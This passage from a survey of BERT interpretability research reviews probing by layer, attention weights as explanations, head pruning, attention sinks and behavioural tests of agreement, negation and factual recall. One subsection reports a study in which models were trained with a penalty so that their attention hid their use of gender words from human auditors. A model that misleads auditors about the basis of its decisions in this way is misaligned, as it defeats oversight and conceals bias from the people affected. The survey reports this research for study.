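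Niu and colleagues argue that it does not. They call the measure a "layer torque" because multiplying each gain by its layer number gives small, late gains a lot of leverage. In the invented example above, the 2-point gain at layer 10 adds 20 to the sum, while the 8-point gain at layer 1 adds only 8.

A task can also have a high expected layer because its gains are evenly spread, rather than late. A task with equal gains from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. In Tenney's results, every task had its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in the first. A higher expected layer may therefore only mean that the remaining gains are more spread out. The evenness of the gains closely follows the pipeline order (r = −0.869 for a measure of unevenness) and is closely related to task difficulty (r = −0.879). On this reading, coreference has a high expected layer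 because it is hard and layers throughout the model each help a little.

Their other objection, that layer numbers are only ranks and so shouldn't be averaged, matters less. Niu and colleagues tried a measure that uses ranks alone, scoring each task by how strongly its gains shrink with depth. The scores run from 0.659 for part of speech down to 0.261 for relations between entities, and they still correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02). So Tenney and colleagues found a real difference between the tasks. But all eight scores are positive, and a task that BERT handled mainly in its upper layers would have a negative score. Niu and colleagues suggest that surface, syntactic and semantic information may run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic part spread more evenly. The 2019 data fit that description as well as they fit a pipeline.

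They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to put on each token and each layer, separately for every sentence. They trained it on Jawahar's ten tasks with 20 seeds and recorded the top-weighted layer after each of 30 passes through the training data. Tau was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The top-weighted layer changed from seed to seed and from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense. The top-weighted token was far more stable. For tense, it was the verb, or the word ending that marks the tense, at almost every layer.

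The exception was tree depth, where GridLoc gave the most weight to different words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most weight around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7, although both are parts of speech and belong to the same stage of the pipeline.

### Distance between words

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced Tenney's results on BERT-base and proposed another explanation for them. Tasks differ in how far apart the relevant words are. Naming an entity usually requires a few neighbouring tokens, while a grammatical dependency can link words at opposite ends of a sentence. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, a task could appear "higher" because its test examples are longer.

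They sorted the test examples by the distance between the outermost words involved and computed the expected layer for each range. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range. But when they compared only long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short entities (three to five), the order reversed. By varying the mix of distances for each of seven tasks, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings, though many of the 196 require extreme mixtures. Milder adjustments also had large effects. When they gave two tasks the same mix of distances, the gap between their expected layers shrank by 86% in one case and grew more than fiftyfold in another.

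Jawahar's paper provides similar evidence. It tested whether probes could predict whether a verb was singular or plural when other nouns stood between the verb and its subject. With no nouns in between, the probe was 90.9% accurate at layer 1 and peaked at 95.7% at layer 8. With four, it was 20% accurate at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. The task is syntactic in both cases, but the low layers do nearly as well as the best layer only when the subject and verb are close together.

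### Other models

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, compared BERT with two models of the same size: XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA, which learns to spot tokens that another model has replaced. They probed each layer on five tasks, using description length instead of accuracy. Compared with BERT, linguistic information was concentrated in lower layers in XLNet and in higher layers in ELECTRA. They suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some of this information near the top because they must turn their representations back into specific words, whereas ELECTRA has to judge whether a word fits its context. Further training on a reasoning task usually moved the concentration towards earlier layers.

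These results concern where linguistic information sits overall, so they do not contradict the claim that syntax comes before semantics. But they mean that a finding such as "syntax is in the middle layers" may not hold in another model, even one of the same shape.

Fayyaz and colleagues also found a flaw in the centre of gravity measure, which infers a layer's importance from the weight a probe learns for it. If one layer's vectors are ten times shorter than the others, the probe needs ten times the weight to get the same contribution from that layer. XLNet's input vectors are much shorter than those of its later layers, and an earlier study had concluded from their large weights that XLNet relied heavily on them for coreference. BERT's vectors are of similar length in every layer, so the distortion there is probably small. Still, the correlation of 0.319 comes from a flawed measure and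 is weak evidence against the pipeline. GridLoc also infers importance from learned weights, so it may have the same flaw.

Some later studies do find an order. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same pipeline in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, but questioned how neat it was. The broadest evidence comes from the October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's *Model Internal Sleuthing*, titled *Echoes of BERT*. It tested 25 models on eight English tasks and reported that the old hierarchy persists, with part of speech and dependencies first, then entities and semantic roles, then coreference and relations. The original version had covered word identity and inflection, and the version published in July 2026 returned to those topics, with no mention of the pipeline in its title or abstract. The omission is not a retraction, but the published paper is weaker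 support for a full pipeline than the October version was.

The word-level results cover models from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, in six languages. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (here, past tense), and checked them against random labels. Linear probes identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy declined with depth, falling from 90% to 30% in one BERT-like model. Accuracy on inflection in English stayed above 90% at every layer. In the 2026 version, Li and Subramani say that transformers keep inflection available throughout but lose word identity as they form compact representations that help with prediction. Word identity is bound to be easy to read close to the input, but inflection has no particular place in the pipeline order.

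Larger models may follow the pipeline order even less closely. A LessWrong post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, examined the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct for relations between two items and analogies between four. Both were strongest in layers 12 to 16, faded, and returned in layers 25 to 33. A Qwen model with 80 layers had the same double peak. The 2019 papers studied different properties, but a single progression from simple to abstract would not produce two peaks.

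Later evidence narrows claim 4, that the layers follow the order surface, syntax, semantics. Surface information is easiest to recover from the lower layers, and for word identity this also holds in many other models. Among the other tasks, grammar tends to come earlier, but how strongly depends on the measure, the distance between words and the labels on the tasks. All of this evidence is about what information can be recovered from each layer, which doesn't establish the order in which BERT uses it.

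## Attention weights as evidence

Someone has to train a probe, but attention weights come straight from the model, so many researchers took them as a more direct view of what it was doing. If αᵢⱼ is the weight that a head puts on token j when it updates token i, and vⱼ is token j's value vector, the head's output is

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights depend only on queries and keys, but the output also depends on the values. Here is an invented head with three tokens and two-number value vectors:

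| Token | Value vector | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 0) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| movie | (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| dull | (0, 4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both sets of weights give the output (1.6, 0.8), so the rest of the model receives the same input either way. But a heat map would highlight "film" for weights A and "movie" for weights B. In both cases "dull" supplies the whole second number with a weight of only 0.2, because its value vector is long. A token with a zero value vector could have a weight of 0.9 and add nothing to the output.

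Exact coincidences like this are rare in real models, but different attention weights can produce the same output without them. Each value vector in BERT-base has 64 numbers, so matching a given output with weights that sum to one means meeting 65 conditions. A text with more than 65 tokens has more weights than conditions, so infinitely many other sets of positive weights produce exactly the same output.

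### Do the weights explain a prediction?

The dispute over attention weights as evidence began with an older design than BERT. In this design, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a decision. Each text gets only one set of weights, and papers often presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the decision.

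In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights gave faithful explanations, meaning that the highly weighted words were responsible for the output. If they were, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient (how fast the output changes as the word's input changes) and the effect of deleting the word. On movie reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between weights and gradients averaged only 0.37. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, tau rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

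"Attention is not Explanation" also tested the expectation that different attention weights would give different predictions. Holding the rest of the model fixed, it searched for weights as unlike the originals as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and it often found them. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. An exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few telltale words determine the prediction.

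In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision far more often than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed it.

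"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) ranked the items a text classifier attended to, either by attention weight or by gradient, then removed them from the top down until the classifier's decision flipped. Ranking by gradient usually required fewer removals. For every model that mixed context into its word vectors, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight ranking did. In models without this mixing, the weights did about as well as gradients or better. Mixing adds information about neighbouring words to each vector, so the weight on a word's position doesn't apply to that word alone.

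### The reply, and models trained to mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test would need a single model that learns to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights on every text. They also objected that attention might be *an* explanation without being the only one. Under some definitions, an explanation only has to be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and a rival explanation doesn't refute it.

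"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news tasks, replacing the learned weights with equal weights lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, by less than 0.01. Those datasets therefore can't show whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, so the paper dropped them.

Next they trained the opponent, and it worked. On movie reviews its F1 was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights. The weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, however. To see whether they were as informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed several sets of weights on a simple network that processes each word without context, and measured its F1:

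| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from reviews | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained opponent | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights help a different network do the task, so they contain information about which words matter for it. The adversarial model's weights help much less on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary training produces sensible weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights show why a model made a particular decision, since the adversarial model made nearly the same decisions with weights that were mostly much less useful to the other network.

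Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, imagined an auditor checking whether a model relies on gender. They added a penalty to training, R = −λ log(1 − a), where a is the total attention weight on a list of forbidden words and λ sets the penalty's strength. In one task, BERT labelled biographies as male or female, and the correct labels depended entirely on the pronouns. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy, with an average of 80.8% of the attention on gender words. With the penalty, accuracy was 99.9% and attention on those words was below 0.001%. BERT reached only 72.8% accuracy when the pronouns were removed, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

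Simpler models did this in two ways. A recurrent network moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, so it still labelled over 99% of biographies correctly when Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on pronouns to zero. A model that could not move information between words instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors, which offset their small weights, as with "dull" in the example above.

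Three graduate students also read biographies highlighted by attention weight and judged whether gender had influenced a model's choice between "physician" and "surgeon". They answered yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated weights, although both models used gender. The sample was tiny, and ordinary models aren't trained with the penalty that produced the manipulated weights. Still, those weights looked plausible while hiding the model's use of gender, so an audit can't rely on plausibility alone.

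*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed repairs, including one that accounts for the length of the vectors. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) identifies a further problem, that later layers can use the pattern of weights itself as information. For instance, a model could encode that a review is negative by putting its weight on a comma.

Newer work treats attention weights more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a language model was told not to use a word and sometimes used it anyway. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. A few heads could still differ, but a heat map of these averages would not explain the failures. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*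 (2025) still offers attention scores as a partial explanation, but the evidence for it comes from a test that removes the top-weighted sentences.

Claim 5, that attention weights explain individual predictions, failed. The weights reliably identify the reasons for a decision only in models that don't mix context into their vectors, and every transformer mixes context. BERT-base also has 144 sets of weights, so an analyst has to choose which to use. Wiegreffe and Pinter did show that the weights are not arbitrary, and a heavily weighted item tends to matter more than a random one.

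### Heads that track one grammatical relation

Claims about a head's general behaviour are more modest than claims about single predictions. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each head in BERT-base as a ready-made grammar tool. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. This method needs no training, so it avoids the problem of probes that memorise their labels.

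Many grammatical relations are easy to guess from position. English adjectives usually stand just before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word would appear to link adjectives to the nouns they modify. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the analysis on BERT-large with different text and added a copy of the model with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct links for the best head on each relation.

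| Relation | BERT-base head | Fixed distance | BERT-large head | Fixed distance | Random-weight head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

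The determiner and object heads beat the fixed-distance rule by about 40 points or more in both studies. For adjectives and adverbs, most of the accuracy could come from position alone. Picking the best of 384 heads in BERT-large will favour heads that score well by chance, but Htut and colleagues picked the best random-weight head in the same way, and it always scored far below the best trained head.

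No single attention head captures grammar as a whole. Clark and colleagues' best all-round head found 34.5% of grammatical links, against 26.3% for always linking a word to the next one. Trees that Htut and colleagues built from single heads were also little better than a chain of neighbouring words. The structural probe recovered far more of the tree from BERT's representations, so someone who looked only at attention maps would underestimate how much syntax the model represents.

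In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found similar heads in translation models, but the results depended on the training text. In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a verb's subject was 77% accurate, compared with 45% for a baseline that used only position. In a model trained on a standard collection of translated text, the figures were 45% and 35%. Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles require more attention to the subject because their verbs vary more in grammatical person. First- and second-person subjects make up 53% of all subjects in the subtitles and 9% in the other collection.

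Claim 6, Clark and colleagues' finding that certain individual heads correspond well to particular grammatical relations, held up against a random-weight baseline, in a larger model and with a different set of annotations. But a high attention weight only shows where a head attends. Showing that BERT depends on these heads for its grammar would require an intervention. The section "Located facts and circuits" covers induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text and have better causal evidence behind them.

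### Removing heads

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that removing a single attention head usually doesn't damage a model, as it should if heads specialise. The experiments used a BERT further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a large English–French translation model. Removing the 96 heads in one part of the translation model one at a time changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those it improved.

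Heads that matter little individually can still matter jointly. If two heads do the same job, the model can do without either one but may need at least one of them. Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those their gradient-based score rated least important, and could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply.

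Voita and colleagues removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, penalised the expected number of open gates, and continued training until nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed. On the standard collection, they removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence, and BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 0.15 points from about 30. On subtitles, they removed heads from every part of the model, leaving 28 of 144, and BLEU fell by 0.13 points from 32.4. A model with only the remaining heads did somewhat worse when trained from scratch, so the extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished model can do without them.

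In these models, pruning tended to remove heads with a recognisable function last. When 17 of the 48 heads were left, they still performed all the functions that Voita and colleagues had identified. Some functions also moved between heads, as those that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Pruning followed by training therefore shows what a smaller model can learn to do, which may differ from how the original model worked.

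Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether the parts of BERT that survive pruning perform better than randomly chosen parts. For each of nine language tasks, they removed attention heads and feed-forward networks while the model kept at least 90% of its performance. They then reset the surviving parts to their pretrained weights, retrained them on the task, and did the same with random selections of equal size. The random selections mostly performed as well. Even selections that favoured the discarded parts had an average score of 0.67 across the tasks, compared with 0.52 for a similarly pruned BERT that started from random weights.

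Most of the selections were more than half the size of the full model, so a random one would include many of the "good" parts. Stronger evidence came when Prasanna and colleagues repeated the pruning with five seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the small task-specific layer added to BERT. Agreement between the seeds on which heads survived was 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

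In apparent contradiction, Michel and colleagues had found that the heads that mattered most on one dataset tended to matter most on another, with a correlation above 0.5. But they compared the two datasets on one trained model. Both results can be true if each training run produces its own set of important heads, in which case a list of BERT's important heads describes only one run.

Claim 7, that most heads can be removed with little loss in performance, holds in a narrower form, for heads removed one at a time with the others left in place. Translation models that received further training also worked with most of their heads removed together, but Michel and colleagues' models, which received no further training, deteriorated long before that many heads were removed.

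### Attention to separators

Clark and colleagues also noticed that BERT directs much of its attention to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage and has no meaning of its own. In layers 6 to 10, separators received over half of all attention. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in a text of 128 tokens would get about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word, because its weights have to sum to one. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator. The gradients also fit this account, since from layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to separators had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Another possibility was that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. Heads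 updating a separator should then attend widely, but they put over 90% of their attention on the separators themselves.

The same pattern later turned up in large models that predict the next token, where it became known as an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token, whatever it is. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Xiao and others explained it in 2023 much as Clark and colleagues had: attention with no good match has to go somewhere, and every later token can see the first one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so they can't depend on meaning. In Llama-2, the sink appears around layer 2, where the first token's representation suddenly becomes much longer. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) formalizes the argument for tasks where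 the right response depends on a trigger.

Attention sinks vary in where they form and what produces them. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that sinks in one translation model follow the type of token, such as language tags and punctuation, rather than its position. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and described weaker sinks that form in the middle layers and may later vanish. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the components that produce GPT-2's sink and reported that other models have sinks despite lacking one or another of these components. An explanation of GPT-2's sink therefore doesn't necessarily apply to BERT's attention to separator tokens.

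*Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that removing sinks can severely harm models that generate text from left to right, so the sink is not dispensable even if a head uses it to do nothing. This is compatible with the null-operation idea, because a head without a sink has to put its attention weight on tokens with real content. The harm is minor in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several rounds and attend in both directions, as BERT does.

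Some disagreement about BERT remains. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) presents the null-operation theory but also describes BERT's special tokens as "global semantic aggregators", which is close to the reading that Clark and colleagues rejected for separators. Later work narrows claim 8, that attention to separators works as a null operation. It supports the idea that heads need somewhere to put unused attention, but the mechanism differs between models, and some models depend on having that place.

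## Behavioural tests and repeated training runs

Researchers can also study a model without opening it up, by choosing inputs carefully and recording what comes out. For grammar, the usual tool is the minimal pair: two sentences that differ in one word, only one of them grammatical. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used pairs like this one:

- The farmer near the parents smiles.
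- The farmer near the parents smile.

The model gets the pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the first sentence, so guessing scores 50%. "Parents" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number. A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would get this pair wrong.

Thousands of correct answers would mean that the model tracks the subject, or something that usually goes with it. They wouldn't show which layers or heads do this, or whether the model follows a general rule or relies on many familiar word patterns. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) calls such evidence indirect, and notes that other researchers suspected shortcuts such as matching every verb to the first noun. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, since the model may have seen the verb too rarely. Most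 of the checks below therefore change the test sentences to rule out one shortcut at a time.

### Agreement across intervening nouns

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) worried that a model could choose "bark" over "barks" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They took real sentences with at least three words between the two words that must agree, and replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form. Their main model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time. In English, it chose the right form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones, while always picking the more frequent form scored 65.9% and 42.5%. It did better in Italian, Hebrew and Russian, scoring 92% to 96% on the originals and 81% to 89%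 on the nonsense. They concluded that such networks acquire real grammatical competence, although the English figures came from only 41 original sentences.

Marvin and Linzen reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year, using the same kind of network trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, which let them test constructions that are rare in ordinary text. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) ran most of these pairs through BERT, blanking out the verb and comparing the scores BERT gave to its two forms.

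| What stands between subject and verb | Example | LSTM (%) | BERT-base (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| Subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 84 | 88 |
| Object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 89 | 85 |

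The LSTM did little better than guessing when a phrase or clause came between the subject and the verb. When an object relative clause containing a singular attractor separated a plural subject from its verb, the LSTM was right only 18% of the time.

BERT did about as well as people. On real Wikipedia sentences it scored 96% to 97%, whether there was one attractor or four. Goldberg had expected it to do worse than the LSTM, because attention has no built-in way to represent word order beyond a marker for each position. The comparison with the LSTM is loose, since BERT had more training data and could read the words after the verb.

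BERT-base also scored 83% on Gulordava's nonsense sentences, which Goldberg took as a sign of real syntactic generalisation. But 311 of the 383 pairs had no attractor, 63 had one and nine had two, so the test provided little evidence about the difficult cases.

In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) used Marvin and Linzen's templates to generate large sets of nonsense sentences, such as "The gift in the origins reflects", in which any attractor had the opposite number from the subject. BERT did nearly as well as before on most templates without an attractor, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when a phrase or clause containing an attractor separated the subject and verb.

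They then took real Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word at a time. In sentences with attractors, replacing the subject or the attractor made little difference, but replacing the verb or words close to it could seriously reduce BERT's accuracy. This happened even when the nearby words belonged to a different clause, where a general agreement rule wouldn't depend on them. BERT also tended to do better on the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training text, than on Marvin and Linzen's, so memorised wording probably helped.

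A smaller change also lowers the scores. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) kept the sentences sensible but replaced the handful of verbs in the usual templates with about a thousand. The score of one version of BERT-large fell from 90% to 73% on agreement pairs from BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs. GPT-2's score fell from 96% to 76% on sentences with a prepositional phrase.

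Counting every verb equally may be too harsh, because a model rarely produces most of those verbs in a given sentence. Newman and colleagues therefore also measured

likely behaviour = Σ p(correct form) ÷ Σ [p(correct form) + p(incorrect form)]

where both sums run over all the verbs. This is the chance that the model uses the right form when it produces one of the verbs on the list. It came to 81% for BERT and 84% for GPT-2 in the two cases above. The models agreed better on verbs they considered likely, which fits Lasri's finding about familiar wording.

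*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracks how agreement develops in small next-token models, with ten seeds for each model size. At first the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", because "is" is more common. They then became sensitive to the preceding word, which raised accuracy on plural sentences and lowered it on singular sentences with a plural attractor. Accuracy rose in all conditions only later. The models therefore used the shortcuts that critics had suspected before moving beyond them, though the details varied somewhat with the seed. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) finds that most of the next-token models it tested reproduce the best-known human attraction error, but also show many effects that don't occur in people.

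Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, with 1,015 results. Methods varied so much that they compared accuracy only on BLiMP, which has 67,000 sentence pairs covering 12 grammatical phenomena. The average score was 72%, but this understates what the larger models can do because it includes models trained on as little as about a million tokens. The best model matched or beat people on most phenomena. The median was over 85% for subject-verb agreement and under 75% for binding, which governs what a word like "himself" can refer to. They also describe models as weaker on filler-gap sentences, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" supplies the missing object of "find", but they don't list filler-gap among the categories below 75%.

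The review also shows how narrow the evidence is. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. In 69% of the articles, the researchers tested only English. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), however, covered many languages and found that BERT handled agreement well, though slightly less well as distance and the number of distracting nouns grew.

Claim 9, that language models handle agreement across intervening nouns, is therefore graded "narrowed". It holds for BERT on ordinary sentences with likely verbs, but it did not hold for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, and BERT's accuracy is close to chance on nonsense sentences. People rarely write such sentences, so the failure may matter little in practice, but the original argument that models learn an abstract rule depended on them. The section "Does the model use the information a probe finds?" covers experiments that change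 grammatical number inside a model.

### Negation

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, borrowed test sentences from psychology. One set contained 72 simple statements such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". Ettinger compared the probabilities BERT gave to the matching category ("bird") and a mismatched one ("tree") as endings for each sentence. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negative ones. After "A robin is not a", for example, it still gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree".

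The 0% is not conclusive, because BERT learned to predict likely words rather than true ones. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone would write it. Ettinger also tested 16 sentences from another study, including some that people might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". On the natural negative sentences, BERT-base preferred the true ending 87.5% of the time and BERT-large 100%. On the unnatural negative ones, both scored 0% again. Ettinger suspected that the natural statements were more common in the training text, and warned that all the sets were small.

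People briefly show a similar pattern. The psychologists who wrote the robin sentences had measured the N400, a brain response that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. It was smaller for "bird" than for the other ending in both cases. Ettinger chose the sentences partly because this result suggested they were likely to expose a model that predicts words by association.

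Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale. They inserted "not" or a similar word into 42,867 factual fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the answers before and after. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". For most types of question, the correlation between its two rankings of possible answers was above 0.84. Kassner and Schütze concluded that such models barely distinguish positive from negative sentences.

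Their other measure, the share of questions on which BERT-large's first answer stayed the same when the question was negated, gives a different impression. It ranged from 0.3% for dates of birth to 54.2% for one group of Wikidata facts, and in most groups the first answer changed more often than not. Some of the changes were right. For example, BERT-large answered "Toyota" for "Lexus is owned by ___" and "Ferrari" for the negated version. A new answer may be no better than the old one, and the date-of-birth answers were often nonsense, but a model that ignored "not" would give the same answer every time.

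In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde and others (2023) used GPT-3 to expand Ettinger's robin sentences from 18 pairs to 750. Across 22 models, accuracy was 20% to 57% lower on their enlarged sets than on the originals, so the small sets had made the models look more capable than they were. But they also found that BERT often changed its answer when the sentence became negative, and suggested that the size of the earlier test sets had skewed the conclusion about negation.

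Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch to fill in blanks in an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. It memorised about 90% of the statements it had seen but got about 20% of new ones right. After further training to label statements true or false, it scored 100% on new ones. BERT can therefore learn negation, but filling in blanks didn't teach it to apply negation to new cases.

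Claim 10, that BERT ignores negation, holds in a narrower form. Adding "not" does change BERT's predictions, but on simple category statements it often changes them in the wrong way. This finding is about the pretrained model, and further training can change this behaviour.

### Reading out facts by filling blanks

The questions that Kassner and Schütze negated came from Petroni and others (2019), who asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether BERT could serve as a store of facts. They turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Platonism is named after ___", and counted how often the model's first choice was right. Kassner and Schütze's data imply that BERT-large was right on about 31% of 34,039 facts from Wikidata and about 9% of 5,527 facts about people's births and deaths. BERT was competitive with databases that software had extracted from text, without being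 trained for the task.

Kassner and Schütze tested how robust these answers were by putting a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. For "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", the answer changed from Moscow to Kiev. The table gives the share of BERT-large's correct answers that became wrong.

| Type of fact | A random word in front | A plausible wrong answer in front | The same, with 20 neutral sentences in between |
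|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 11.7% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Wikidata, one correct answer per subject, shared by many subjects | 22.1% | 59.9% | 41.2% |
| Common-sense facts | 52.1% | 82.9% | 70.6% |

Kassner and Schütze read this as a sign of shallow pattern matching, reasoning that people would ignore the extra word, but they did not test people. BERT had answered correctly without the extra word, and being distracted by it does not mean BERT had not learned the fact. The experiment is stronger evidence against using BERT as a database than against the idea that it has learned facts.

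Cao and others (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that BERT's good scores came mainly from biased prompts. The wording of a question pushes BERT towards certain answers, whatever the subject, and these were also common correct answers in the test data. If half the people in a test set were born in London, a model that answered "London" to every question about birthplaces would score 50% without knowing where anyone was born.

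Other researchers had raised the scores by training prompts on known facts instead of writing them by hand. Zexuan Zhong, Dan Friedman and Danqi Chen (2021) showed that these prompts could pick up regularities in the training facts, such as which answers are common. Trained prompts got some answers right even with a model whose weights were random. Control tasks exposed the same problem in probes. It undermines the later, higher estimates more than Petroni's, which used handwritten prompts.

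Claim 11, that facts can be read out of a model by having it fill in blanks, is also graded "narrowed". BERT completes many factual sentences correctly, but the percentage does not measure how many facts it has learned, because good guesses inflate it and clumsy wording may hide some of them. A correct answer also does not show where in the model a fact might be, which the section "Located facts and circuits" covers.

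### Does word order matter in training?

In 2021, Sinha and others published *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis: Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little*. They trained BERT-style models on text with the words of each sentence shuffled. The models still did well on many standard language tasks after further training on ordinary sentences. Sinha and others concluded that pretraining succeeds mostly by teaching models which words occur together. The shuffled models also did surprisingly well on some syntax probes, which is one more reason to question what those probes measure.

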